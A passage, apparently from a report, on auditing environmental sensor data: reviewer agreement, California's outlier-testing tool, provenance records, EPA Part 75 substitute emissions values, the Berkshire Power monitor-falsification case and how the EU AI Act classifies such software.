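Jones and colleagues recommend more specific guidelines, continuing training and, where accuracy matters, review by several people. Their experiment shows that general guidelines are not enough. Some experienced participants deleted bad values instead of replacing them with a "no data" code, as the protocol required, and the researchers had not reminded them to do so. The French evaluators also had a protocol, and they met online to discuss difficult cases.

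The most useful specific proposal is to record the sensor's readings before and after each calibration, because this replaces a guess with a measurement. Jones and colleagues also suggest a standard waiting time before a recalibrated sensor's readings count as valid. In the worked example, this would make both technicians choose the same offset, but the offset could still be wrong if the wait was too short. They therefore propose setting the waiting time from laboratory tests, past calibrations or the manufacturer's advice.

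An agency can also test whether its guidelines work. Wirz, Sutter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing the Reproducibility and Replicability of Supervised AI/ML*, borrow a method from social science for people who label training data. The team writes a detailed rulebook, and each member labels the same practice sample alone. The team then calculates Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

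An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wirz and colleagues generally want at least 0.8 before anyone labels real data. The correction for chance matters when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 per cent of readings and disagree on 5 per cent of them. If they had flagged readings at random, they would have disagreed on only 9.5 per cent, so alpha is just 0.47 even though they agree on 95 per cent. For long projects, Wirz and colleagues repeat the trial every few months because labellers' standards can drift.

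A high alpha shows only that people agree. A team that follows a bad rule carefully will score close to 1, so an agency should also compare some of its corrections with independent measurements, such as those from a second, freshly calibrated sensor.

Review by several people catches slips such as the −3 offset, but Jones and colleagues accept that many networks lack the resources to review everything this way. The results suggest that a second opinion is more useful on calibrations, where it could have changed a lot, than on temperature, where it would have changed almost nothing. But even at five minutes each, reviewing 28 calibrations would take 140 minutes, more than half the median time that participants spent on the whole year of data.

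Software could reduce that burden by providing the second opinion. The technician would first choose an offset without seeing the software's. The software would then calculate its own and send the case to another person only if the two differed by more than the sensor's accuracy, as −5.4 and −7.62 do. It should also check whether the technician made a drift correction at all, since disagreement about that mattered more. The ordinary range check should run again on the corrected record. The minimum pH that pyhydroqc allowed at the Mendon site was 7.4, so the check would have flagged the corrected value of 5.09.

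At least two people should independently label a sample of the data used to test an AI model, and developers should publish the score between those people beside the model's. If two hydrographers reach an F1 of 0.6 against each other, a model that scores 0.58 against one of them matches that person's labels about as well as a colleague would. Where the two people disagree on a reading, developers can look for outside evidence or leave the reading out of the score, since either label could be wrong.

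## California's outlier tool: a record of every test and edit

Two technicians can correct the same drift in different but defensible ways, so an auditor needs to know which correction the technician chose and why. California's Department of Water Resources (DWR) supplies water to 27 million people and 750,000 acres of farmland. More than 21 of its work units collect water data, about 100 million readings a year in total, and their review methods differ, so an auditor there may struggle to find out what a technician chose and why. *Developing trustworthy monitoring data*, by Bobra, Letson and colleagues, describes a tool that offers every unit the same tests for outliers, which are readings unusually far from the rest.

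State law requires the department to publish data of known quality, but its public data exchange serves raw readings with no information about their quality. More than 2 million people query the exchange during flood season, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's project page, *Developing trustworthy environmental monitoring data*. Most units don't publish checked data automatically, so anyone who wants it has to ask the unit that collected it.

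### Tests with adjustable settings

The tool runs in a web browser. A user uploads a file of readings, picks a test, chooses its settings and looks at the result on a graph. The user can then change the settings and run the test again. The tool had nine tests at the time of the paper, and Bobra and colleagues name four of them: a range test, a search for missing values, and two statistical tests, the Z-score and Tukey's interquartile range.

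Most of the nine come from the department's own guidance. Bosworth, Koohafkan and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier Detection Test Best Practices*, group 15 tests largely by how much human supervision they need:

| Group | Tests | The expert's part |
|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended | Gaps, message format, location, sensor range, seasonal or local range, flatline | Sets the seasonal and local limits; most of the rest can run unattended |
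| Recommended | Z-score, Tukey's range, spike, rate of change | Tunes the thresholds and investigates flags before rejecting readings |
| Suggested or experimental | Related variables, weakened signal, neighbouring sensor, known relationships, machine learning | Sets up the test, supervises it and investigates its flags |

The statistical tests need an expert because their results depend heavily on the settings. Suppose ten pH readings consist of two of 7.9, five of 8.0, two of 8.1 and one of 12.0. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a reading and the mean. The 12.0 raises the mean to 8.4 and the standard deviation to 1.27, so its Z-score is only 2.8 and a limit of 3 would not flag it. No reading in a set of ten can score above 2.85, because the maximum for n readings is (n − 1)/√n. Tukey's test bases its limits on the middle half of the data, which one extreme reading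 hardly affects. It would accept only values from 7.85 to 8.25, so it would flag the 12.0.

A user who saw the Z-score test miss the 12.0 could sensibly lower the limit to 2.5 and run the test again. But a user could also keep adjusting the limit until the test flagged an inconvenient reading, such as one that would force the department to change how it moves water. The final settings might look the same in both cases, so a useful record has to include the abandoned runs.

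Bosworth and colleagues ask each unit to document why it chose its seasonal ranges and any later changes to them. They also recommend setting the ranges from data that include very wet and very dry years.

### What the trials covered

The developers watched seven staff from three divisions use the tool to look for outliers and missing values. They made 28 recommendations from these sessions and carried out 13. Three staff then recorded themselves using the improved version, which led to only two more recommendations, both minor. The tool is therefore probably easy to use, but the trials did not measure how many faults it found or how many good readings it flagged. The trials also showed that staff had not fully adopted the department's recommended tests, possibly because some had never heard of them.

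The project page says the tool saves hundreds of hours of staff time but gives no measurement. Even 500 hours would be only about 24 hours for each of the 21 units.

Bobra and colleagues also built a machine-learning prototype to find outliers in 35 years of pH readings from the Barker Slough Pumping Plant. The archive had no quality labels, so they ran six statistical tests and applied the label "poor" to the readings the tests flagged and to some others chosen at random. For each new reading, the model finds the three most similar labelled readings and assigns the majority label. It compares readings on six features, such as how closely the past week's readings follow those of the week before.

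The researchers trained the model on the first 24.5 years and set the rest aside for testing, but they report no score. Even a high score would mean little, because the labels came from the six tests, and a model that matched them would mostly find faults that those tests already catch.

Bobra and colleagues do not describe any log of the tests a user has run or the readings a user has changed. The department plans to publish raw and reviewed readings together, with informative flags, as part of a future automatic system. Bobra and colleagues suggest that customised settings can pass on experienced employees' knowledge to new staff. Saved settings would be one part of a provenance record.

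### What an auditor needs to rebuild a value

An auditor with a full provenance record can reproduce the published value from the raw reading. Campbell, Rustad and colleagues (2013), in *Quantity is Nothing without Quality*, say this requires the untouched raw data, the source file, the criteria for rejecting readings, the method for filling gaps and the model's parameters. Each version of the data, the program and the model also needs its own identifier. For its database of ocean measurements, USGS also requires a record of every value that staff edit, replace or delete, with their reasons.

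Dates matter because an auditor may have to decide whether an error was avoidable. When a USGS audit finds that approved data need revision, the auditor records whether the information required to correct them was available when the data were approved or arrived later. The wrong value could be the same either way, but the analyst and approver made a mistake only if the information was already available.

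PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, offers a general way to organise such a record. It has three basic elements:

- An entity is a thing, such as a reading or a rating curve.
- An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, as a screening run or a review does.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

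PROV connects these elements with standard links. These can show, for example, that a review used a suggested value, or that a published value derives from a raw one. They can also show that one agent acted on behalf of another, so the record can identify the agency responsible for a model's output. PROV doesn't require a reason or an uncertainty, so an agency has to add these itself.

### One reading from sensor to publication

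Suppose a hydrographer called Ortiz has corrected the discharge at the invented gauge after finding new sand on the riverbed. A complete record for the reading of 14:15 on 2 June might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | Stage 5.00 ft, 14:15 on 2 June 2026 (UTC−6) | What the sensor measured before anyone changed the record |
| First calculation | 320 ft³/s, from rating curve 12 | Whether the error lay in the stage or the curve |
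| Software and model | Screening program 3.2, model 7 | Whether a version with a known fault screened the reading |
| Settings | Review at a fault probability of 0.50 or more; 20 passes; seed 4181 | Why the reading went to a person |
| Score | 0.52 | How close the reading was to the cut-off |
| Uncertainty | 0.14 | Whether another run might have given a different result |
| Suggested value | 280 ft³/s | Whether Ortiz followed the model |
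| Decision | Ortiz rejected 280 and entered 262 | Who is responsible for the value |
| Correction | H₀ of 1.5 ft instead of 1.0, from 30 May | How to recalculate 262 |
| Reason | Measured 262 at 5.00 ft on 23 June; new sand; only high flow since last visit was on 30 May | Whether evidence supports the correction and its starting date |
| Time of decision | 10:40 on 24 June 2026 | What evidence Ortiz could have had |
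| Published values | 320 from 15:20 on 2 June; 262 from 10:45 on 24 June | What users saw, and when |

The auditor can use these entries to recalculate 262 from the raw stage and the corrected curve. This doesn't confirm the starting date, but the auditor can check the stage record for a high flow after 2 June that might have brought the sand instead.

If the record kept only the second published value, a forecast based on the 320 that was online on 2 June might look careless.

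In PROV's terms, the review used the suggestion of 280 because Ortiz saw it, but the published value derives from the stage reading and the corrected curve. If Ortiz had accepted 280, the published value would derive from the suggestion. An agency that later found a fault in model 7 could use these links to list every published value that came from the model.

A second hydrographer's approval would add another entry to the record. Under USGS's *Approval Guidance WQ*, which covers water-quality records, the approver considers, among other things, whether the analyst adequately explained the basis for removing values. The approver could not judge this from a list of edits without reasons.

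### Flags, scripts and correction histories

SaQC is an open-source program from Germany's Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research (UFZ). Every test adds a layer to the flag history with the test's name and settings, according to UFZ's *Flags, Flagging Schemes and Histories*. The program's simplest set of labels distinguishes two cases that a blank could represent. "OK" means that at least one test checked the reading and none found a problem, while "UNFLAGGED" means that no test has checked it.

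The order of the tests matters too, because by default SaQC hides flagged readings from later tests. In the pH example, a range test with an upper limit of 9 would flag the 12.0. A Z-score test would then calculate a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 1.27, and the two readings of 7.9 would be 1.4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 0.4. An auditor who ran the two tests in the opposite order would get different scores.

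Schäfer, Palm and colleagues (2023) say in *Reproducible quality control of time series data with SaQC* that the stored information is enough to reproduce the program's output fully. Large environmental observatories already use SaQC daily in automated data processing. But UFZ describes no field for who chose the settings or why. An auditor could see that a range test with a limit of 9 flagged the 12.0, but not why someone chose 9.

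ODM Tools, which participants in the Utah experiment used, saves a technician's edits as a script. Horsburgh, Jones and Reeder (2014) argue in *ODM Tools Python* that this makes corrections traceable and reproducible. The technician edits a copy of the raw series, so anyone can run the script on the original to regenerate the corrected version. Manual decisions can be reproduced this way, as well as automatic tests. But the script for the participant who shifted pH by −3 would reproduce the shift without showing that they probably meant −0.3.

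In Aquarius, the commercial system that includes HydroCorrect, staff choose from several types of correction. The Oklahoma Water Resources Board's draft *Standard Operating Procedure for Data Correction in Aquarius* (2017) gives the example of a fouled sensor that reads 15.2 feet when the true stage is 15.0. Staff apply a correction of −0.2 feet over the period since the last visit. An auditor could repeat this correction from its type, size and dates. Staff can also redraw part of the record freehand, which an auditor could repeat only if the system kept every new value. The procedure lets staff add notes about odd data, but it doesn't require a reason for each correction or describe a log of who made it.

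AquisNet, another data system, has a stricter rule. According to its manual, *Edit time series*, a user who changes values by hand must enter a name and comment for the change before the software will save it. AquisNet then stores the earlier data, the comment, the responsible user, the date and a transaction number. It also recalculates any series that depends on the edited one, so the record of a stage correction needs a link to the discharge values that changed with it.

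Replaying saved edits can also cause errors. HydroServer's *Quality Controlling Data with the QC App* describes software, still in development, that saves edits to a file so they can be replayed later. Depending on how the agency sets it up, the app either creates a new series or overwrites the existing readings. If it overwrote Oklahoma's 15.2 with 15.0, and someone then replayed the −0.2 correction, the result would be 14.8. A script or edit file is therefore useful only with a reference to the exact version of the data it was written for.

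None of these records would fill the whole table for the invented gauge. SaQC keeps the best record of settings, and AquisNet keeps the best record of names and reasons. An agency could combine the two by numbering each test run and each human decision and attaching both numbers to the reading.

### Rerunning a model

Simple rules give the same answer whenever the data and settings are the same, but a model's answer can also change because its developers have updated it. If model 8 scores the reading of 2 June at 0.30, this doesn't show that model 7 was wrong to send it to Ortiz under the rules of the time. To check model 7's score, the auditor has to run model 7, so the agency must keep it. This takes little storage, since a model of HydroGEM's size is about 57 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers may be less willing to keep old versions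 available, so an agency should settle this in the contract.

According to UFZ's *SaQC*, users can combine rules with machine learning in one workflow. The function name and settings of a machine-learning test may not identify the trained model, so the user would also have to record the model's version.

An auditor also needs to know the model's training data. If developers trained model 8 on records that included Ortiz's 262, the model's agreement with that value would not independently support it. If an audit later restored 320, the agency would need to find out which models were trained on the wrong value.

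California's prototype depends on its training data even more directly, because it classifies each reading using the labels of the three nearest readings in that data. An auditor could look up those three, which makes the prototype easier to explain than a neural network. But some of the labels were random. If 5 per cent of sound readings were labelled "poor" by chance, a reading whose three nearest neighbours were all sound would still have a 0.7 per cent chance of being flagged, because at least two of the three might be mislabelled. To rebuild the training set, an auditor would need either the labels or the random seed that produced them.

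Random steps can also change the score when the model and its training data stay the same. Suppose model 7 works like HydroGEM and averages the scores from 20 passes, each with different parts of the network switched off. The scores in the record have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the standard error of their average is 0.14/√20, or about 0.03. If 0.52 is the long-run average, a rerun with a different seed has about a one in four chance of scoring below 0.50. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the software had misapplied its rule when it sent the reading to review.

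Storing the seed prevents this only if the auditor can also reproduce the computing environment, because a different software library or processor can change the random numbers or the rounding. Storing the results of the 20 passes as well is safer. At four bytes each, hourly results for the roughly 9,100 year-round American gauges would take up about 6 gigabytes a year. The stored results record what the model produced at the time, and the auditor can use the seed to check whether the model reproduces them.

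### Whether the reviewer checked

An entry such as "Ortiz, accept, 10:40" shows only that someone using Ortiz's account clicked a button. Automatic logs, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, can record every click without showing whether anyone looked at the graph.

A compulsory comment helps if it contains something an auditor can verify. "Looks fine" would fit any reading. For New York's turbidity spike, a comment such as "crew on the line from 09:00, maintenance entry 212" would point to a record that someone else made. The software could also log which evidence the reviewer opened, such as the maintenance log or the graph from an upstream gauge. Opening a graph doesn't prove that the reviewer studied it, but an acceptance made without opening any evidence would be a good reason to look more closely.

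The record should also show how many readings each click covered. When a sensor takes a reading every 15 minutes, one click on a three-day correction accepts 288 values. If the database marks each value "accepted by Ortiz", an auditor could think Ortiz made 288 separate decisions.

The order of events can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the software records Ortiz's own estimate of 262 at 10:36 and doesn't show the model's 280 until a minute later. The auditor then knows that Ortiz reached that figure without the model's help. This works only if the software saves the first estimate immediately and doesn't let the reviewer change it afterwards. As documented, HydroServer's app would not meet that condition, because the edit history stays in the user's browser until the user saves it, and nobody can recover discarded edits.

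## Power-plant emissions: substitute values set by law

The operator of an American power plant has much less freedom to replace missing data than a hydrographer, who can choose a value to replace a rejected river reading and explain the choice in the record. When a monitor in the plant's chimney fails, the operator has to calculate the missing values by a method set by a federal regulation, Part 75. The calculated values are often higher than the plant's likely emissions.

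The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Part 75 in 1993 for its Acid Rain Program, a cap-and-trade system. EPA caps total sulphur dioxide (SO₂) emissions and divides the cap into tradable one-ton allowances. Each plant must hold enough allowances to cover its emissions for the year. Utah's technicians could leave a long gap in a river record blank, but a blank hour at a power plant would leave that hour's emissions out of the annual total. Operators must therefore report a value for every hour the plant runs, as EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains.

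### What makes an hour valid

The monitors measure the concentration of SO₂ in the exhaust gas, in parts per million (ppm), and the volume of gas flowing up the chimney. They also measure nitrogen oxides, along with carbon dioxide or oxygen to show how much air has diluted the exhaust. Software averages the readings over each hour and calculates the mass of SO₂:

E = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × C × Q

where E is in pounds per hour, C is the concentration in ppm and Q is the flow in standard cubic feet per hour. In an example from EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* (2025), a concentration of 500 ppm and a flow of 25 million cubic feet per hour give 2,075 pounds per hour.

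The federal regulation *§ 75.10 General operating requirements* (eCFR) normally requires at least one reading in each 15-minute quarter of an hour. Two readings at least 15 minutes apart are enough if staff were calibrating or maintaining the monitor during that hour. With fewer readings, the operator loses the data for the whole hour.

The monitor must also have passed its tests. Every day it measures a gas of known concentration, and for SO₂ the error must normally be no more than 5 per cent of the monitor's span, which is roughly the top of its measuring range. A span of 1,000 ppm allows an error of 50 ppm. Every quarter, staff check the monitor at several concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers compare it with an independent reference method in a relative accuracy test audit (RATA). A monitor that comes within 7.5 per cent of the reference needs only one RATA a year.

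If a monitor fails a test, its readings are invalid from that hour until the operator fixes the problem. Missing a test deadline also makes later readings invalid. An unprecedented reading normally counts as valid if the monitor has passed its tests. NASA's software, by contrast, flagged low ozone values because nobody had seen them before.

### How EPA checks the data

Operators send EPA a file of hourly data every quarter. The submission software runs thousands of checks for errors such as wrong arithmetic or missing test results, according to EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022). EPA staff then run further checks for data that meet the rules but look odd. For example, a value may repeat for a long time, or a steady fall in carbon dioxide may suggest that air is leaking into the monitoring system. If staff find a problem, they work with the plant to explain it and, if necessary,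 have the operator resubmit the data.

EPA also audits some plants, on site or remotely. It selects them at random or based on these checks and other analyses. A remote audit can take 12 to 16 weeks. The auditor requests maintenance logs, calibration gas certificates and photographs of the equipment, and asks whether the plant's software corrects measurements before reporting them. An operator who used AI to adjust readings would have to disclose it then.

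### The value for a missing hour

When a monitor has no valid data, the operator can use a certified backup monitor or a reference method. Many plants have no backup, and reference methods are expensive, so operators usually report a substitute value. For SO₂, the value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability. eCFR's *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* defines availability, for an established plant, as the share of its last 8,760 operating hours (equivalent to a full year's running) with valid data. An availability of 95 per cent therefore means that 438 of those hours lack valid data.

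eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gave these values as of August 2026:

| Availability | Shorter gaps | Longer gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 24 hours: that average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | Over 8 hours: that average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
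| 80% to below 90% | Highest recent value | Highest recent value |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Maximum potential concentration |

The percentiles and the highest value come from the last 720 valid hours. The 90th percentile is the value that nine in ten of those hours did not exceed. The maximum potential concentration is an estimate of the most the plant could emit and depends mainly on the sulphur in its fuel.

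Suppose a plant with no equipment for removing SO₂ keeps running while its SO₂ monitor is out of service for 30 hours, with a flow of 25 million cubic feet per hour. The SO₂ concentration was 450 ppm in the hour before the gap and 500 ppm in the hour after, an average of 475 ppm. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 560 ppm and the maximum was 640 ppm. A model that uses the plant's power output and the surrounding readings gives a best estimate of 480 ppm.

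| | Concentration | SO₂ over 30 hours | Above the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's best estimate | 480 ppm | 29.9 tons | |
| Legal value at 96% availability | 560 ppm | 34.9 tons | 5.0 tons |
| Legal value at 85% availability | 640 ppm | 39.8 tons | 10.0 tons |

At 85 per cent availability, the operator needs ten more allowances than the model's estimate would require. If availability fell below 80 per cent and the maximum potential concentration was 1,200 ppm, the operator would have to report 74.7 tons, two and a half times the model's estimate.

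The substitute value also depends on whether the gap lasts longer than 24 hours. At 96 per cent availability, the operator could fill a 24-hour gap with the average of 475 ppm, for a total of 23.7 tons. If the gap lasted one more hour, the higher value of 560 ppm would apply to all 25 hours, and the total would rise to about 29 tons. The extra hour would add 5.4 tons to the record, although the plant probably emits about one ton an hour.

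Plants that remove SO₂ from their exhaust must also show that the equipment was working during the gap. If they can't, they have to report the maximum potential concentration, even for a short gap.

### Why a better estimate can't simply replace the legal value

EPA says it designed the substitute values to be conservatively high so that plants do not under-report their emissions when a monitor is out of service. Because the values rise as availability falls, operators also have a reason to keep their monitors working. If EPA accepted the best estimate of 480 ppm, the operator in the example would save five to ten allowances and lose much of the incentive to repair the monitor quickly.

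A model can also be accurate in tests but wrong about real gaps. Developers usually test a model by hiding random stretches of data, but an operator has some control over when a monitor is off. Suppose the plant switches to coal with more sulphur, which raises the true concentration to 600 ppm, and the monitor then stops for 30 hours. A model without data on the change of coal would still estimate 480 ppm, and the plant would report 7.5 tons less than it emitted. An operator who noticed this would have a reason to let the monitor fail whenever emissions were high.

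The legal substitute values only partly solve this problem. At 96 per cent availability, using 560 ppm would still understate emissions by 2.5 tons over the 30 hours. For a gap of up to 24 hours, the average of the neighbouring hours could miss the increase altogether. Operators can't exploit this often, though, because each missing hour reduces availability.

The incentive also depends on the price of allowances. If they are cheap, ten extra tons may cost less than sending out a technician.

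EPA could change the rule to separate the estimate from the penalty. The plant could then report the model's 29.9 tons and surrender five or ten extra allowances for the gap. Scientists who study air pollution would have more accurate data, and the operator would still face a penalty for the outage. EPA would also need a way to stop operators from choosing whichever model gave the lowest figure. By contrast, an auditor can check the current substitute values with simple arithmetic.

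Part 75 already allows some models. Appendix C, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, lets operators fill gaps with an approved model of their pollution controls if annual availability is at least 90 per cent. The model must be based on the chemistry and engineering of removing the pollutant, so a purely statistical reconstruction probably would not qualify. If availability is below 90 per cent, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the standard substitute values for nitrogen oxides, even if EPA has approved a model.

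An operator can also ask EPA to approve a predictive emissions monitoring system, which calculates emissions from operating data such as temperature and fuel flow. EPA tested such systems in 2003 and 2004 and has approved several for nitrogen oxides at plants that burn gas or oil. These systems permanently replace the chimney monitor and need their own quality checks, so approval doesn't allow other operators to fill gaps in their monitor data with a model.

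### Codes, edits and records

Every hourly value has a method-of-determination code that shows where it came from. eCFR's *§ 75.57 General recordkeeping provisions* lists the codes, including these:

| Code | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certified main monitor |
| 2 | Certified backup monitor |
| 3 | Approved alternative monitoring system |
| 6 | Average of the hours before and after a gap |
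| 8 | 90th percentile |
| 9 | 95th percentile |
| 10 | Highest recent value |
| 12 | Maximum potential concentration |
| 21 | Zero in place of a negative reading |

In the example, the value of 560 ppm would have code 8 and the value of 640 ppm would have code 10. A scientist who wanted the most accurate estimates could use the codes to find these hours and replace their values in a separate copy of the data.

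Some codes cover methods that EPA approves case by case. For one of these, code 54, the regulation counts hours as unavailable, but EPA's *ECMPS Web Client Reporting Instructions* (2025) count them as available. An operator who asked to use a new method under this code would first need to settle which treatment applies, because it could affect the substitute values for later gaps.

The regulation also requires operators to record the cause of each gap and what they did about it. They must keep records for at least three years, but these need not include the individual readings behind each hourly average. For flow and nitrogen oxides, operators leave the measured-value field blank when they report a substitute. An auditor may therefore know which rule produced a value but not what the faulty monitor was reading at the time. The full provenance record for the invented gauge includes that reading.

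People can make only a few edits by hand, such as changing negative concentrations recorded during startup and shutdown to zero and marking them with code 21. New York's staff could set a similar rule for negative flows, but here later users can at least see from the code that the original reading was negative.

Staff can also reject a measured value if, in their engineering judgement, it is clearly wrong. EPA requires them to contact the agency first only if the change would significantly affect reported emissions. The new value has to come from a certified backup monitor, a reference method or the legal substitution procedure, so staff can't choose it themselves. Certified software should calculate any substitute.

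If a plant's main data system fails, EPA lets the operator recover readings from an electronic data logger but not from a paper chart, because someone would have to interpret the line. Operators who rely on the developer's tests of a standard substitution software package must also check that its substitute values are reasonable. For example, they can check that it uses the maximum potential concentration when availability drops below 80 per cent.

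The power to reject readings would be risky if an AI flagged unusual values. Suppose the plant really emits 900 ppm for one hour, between hours of 450 and 500. If the software flags the 900 and staff reject it, a plant with high availability can report 475 instead, which removes 0.9 tons from the record. That is about 0.04 per cent of a full quarter's emissions, so staff might decide they need not tell EPA. But 50 such rejections in a quarter would make the plant under-report by about 44 tons, or 2 per cent.

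### How a plant in Massachusetts passed its audits

Staff at the Berkshire Power Plant, a natural gas plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, falsified its monitor readings. According to the federal charges in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), from January 2009 to March 2011 staff followed a manager's instructions and regularly set the oxygen monitor about 0.5 percentage points too low and the nitrogen oxide monitor about 0.5 ppm too low. The plant's pollution controls needed repairs that would have required a shutdown.

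The oxygen setting mattered because the calculation uses oxygen to correct for dilution. Air contains 20.9 per cent oxygen, so the calculated emission rate is proportional to 1 ÷ (20.9 − O), where O is the measured percentage of oxygen. If the true figure was 15 per cent, a reading of 14.5 would lower the calculated rate by about 8 per cent, even if the nitrogen oxides reading was correct.

In July 2009 a technician reset the monitors to the correct values just before the annual RATA. The monitors passed, with state officials supervising, and staff then restored the false settings. Staff did the same in 2010. By then they had also made a larger change to the oxygen monitor, and they sometimes removed the extra part during the daily calibration and put it back afterwards.

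The contractor that ran the plant day to day, whose own employees had altered the monitors, led the disclosure to regulators (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead*, 2016). The audits had not exposed the scheme. The plant's owner and its management company pleaded guilty in May 2016 (Department of Justice, *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced*). The court ordered them to pay $3.25 million in criminal fines and $1 million to the American Lung Association (Associated Press, 2017). They also paid more than $3 million in a related case about false statements to the regional power grid operator.

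A method-of-determination code could not have revealed the fraud, because the false values came from the main monitor. The high substitute values would not have deterred it either, since they apply only when an operator admits that data are missing. They may make fraud more tempting for operators whose monitors often fail.

### Where AI could help within the current rules

As of early December 2026, EPA does not appear to have issued guidance on AI under Part 75. The latest change in EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*, a list last updated in May 2025, is a temporary rule from April 2020. It let operators keep reporting measured data if the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from completing tests, and it expired in October 2020. The August 2026 text of the record-keeping section lists no amendment since 2011. EPA's reporting instructions and technical answers from late 2025 keep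 the system of substitute values.

Operators could detect faults early with an AI model that predicts each reading from the plant's power output, fuel and other sensors, and alerts a technician when the monitor starts to drift. The technician might fix the monitor before it failed a calibration, or at least complete the repair within 24 hours. Either would avoid the jump of 5.4 tons in the 25th hour of the worked example.

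The model's estimate would only be a reason to inspect the monitor. At Berkshire, the regulations and the plant's quality programme allowed staff to adjust monitors only towards the known value of the calibration gas. Adjusting a monitor to match a model would break that rule, even if the model was usually right.

EPA could also use AI to choose plants for audit. At Berkshire, a program that compared oxygen readings with power output might have detected the readings rising by half a percentage point just before each RATA and falling again afterwards, even without unfalsified data from before 2009. But operators also have good reasons to clean and recalibrate monitors before a RATA, so EPA should respond to such a pattern by asking questions and requesting the calibration records rather than making an accusation.

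EPA should continue to pick some plants at random even if a model selects most of them, just as a river agency should audit a sample of the hours that HydroGEM marks as clean. An unannounced visit would be a better test of a plant like Berkshire, because staff there knew when to correct the monitors.

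## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI software and the people who run it, whereas Part 75 prescribes the value a power plant must report when a monitor fails. The Act's strictest rules on AI in use apply to "high-risk" systems, which must keep logs and allow a person to oversee them. Some duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Most of the software described in the earlier sections would probably not count as high-risk, even where people's safety depends on the data.

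### Safety components and water supply

The Act covers only software that infers its outputs from the data it receives. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people have written. HydroGEM is clearly an AI system under this definition, and a fixed range check is not. HydroCorrect is harder to classify because it may use machine learning to suggest rules but ordinary rules to change the readings. A rule written by a person that replaces readings at a waterworks would be outside the Act, even if it caused as much harm as a model.

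Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers AI systems only if they serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for "non-safety related aspects" of certain functions, including quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion would probably cover software that checks turbidity readings for an annual report, but not software that checks them before a plant doses its water.

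The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the Omnibus became law, give more detail. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting abnormal behaviour or triggering a safe stop. The two water examples are an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a program that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. An AI system is less likely to count as a safety component if a backup system would prevent the harm.

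The Commission also limits the category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical under a 2022 directive. This condition is an interpretation, since Annex III does not state it. The same software would be high-risk at a large city's designated waterworks but not at a small, undesignated one, although a mistake could make people ill in either place.

Lawyers disagree about how wide the category is. McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the draft "a narrow gateway". SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, stresses that the consequences of a malfunction can make a system a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. The Omnibus supports SRD's broader reading, so the Commission may have to widen its draft.

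The draft's electricity examples are the most relevant to sensor data, and they are hard to reconcile. The Commission classes a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of likely outages is not high-risk either, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. The Commission does not discuss missed warnings, which could be dangerous if operators relied on the software. Elsewhere in the draft, it says that human involvement cannot take a system out of an Annex III use.

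### Exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk, even in an Annex III use, if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of completed human work
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

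The provider decides whether an exception applies, documents the reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for this documentation and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. It counts sorting documents into fixed categories as a procedural task, but not scoring data, so HydroGEM's fault probability would probably not qualify. Preparatory work can include providing general background information but not specific recommendations, so a suggested correction would probably not qualify either. Adding a human approval step does not change either result.

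However, whether the exception applies can depend on the order of work. If a hydrographer corrects a record and the software then points out possible mistakes, the exception could apply, because the Commission's examples of improving completed work include systems that flag errors in finished human work. If the software showed its own correction first, the hydrographer's work would not yet be complete and the exception would not apply. The exception therefore favours having people judge first, which can also reduce automation bias. To stay within the exception, the software could not then replace the hydrographer's value with a substantially different one.

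None of the exceptions covers a system that profiles people. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks recruitment decisions but also evaluates the recruiters. If an agency used AI to rate hydrographers on how often they accepted bad suggestions, it would need to assess that tool separately, and the tool might fall under Annex III's entry on managing workers.

### A research tool, a flood record and a treatment plant

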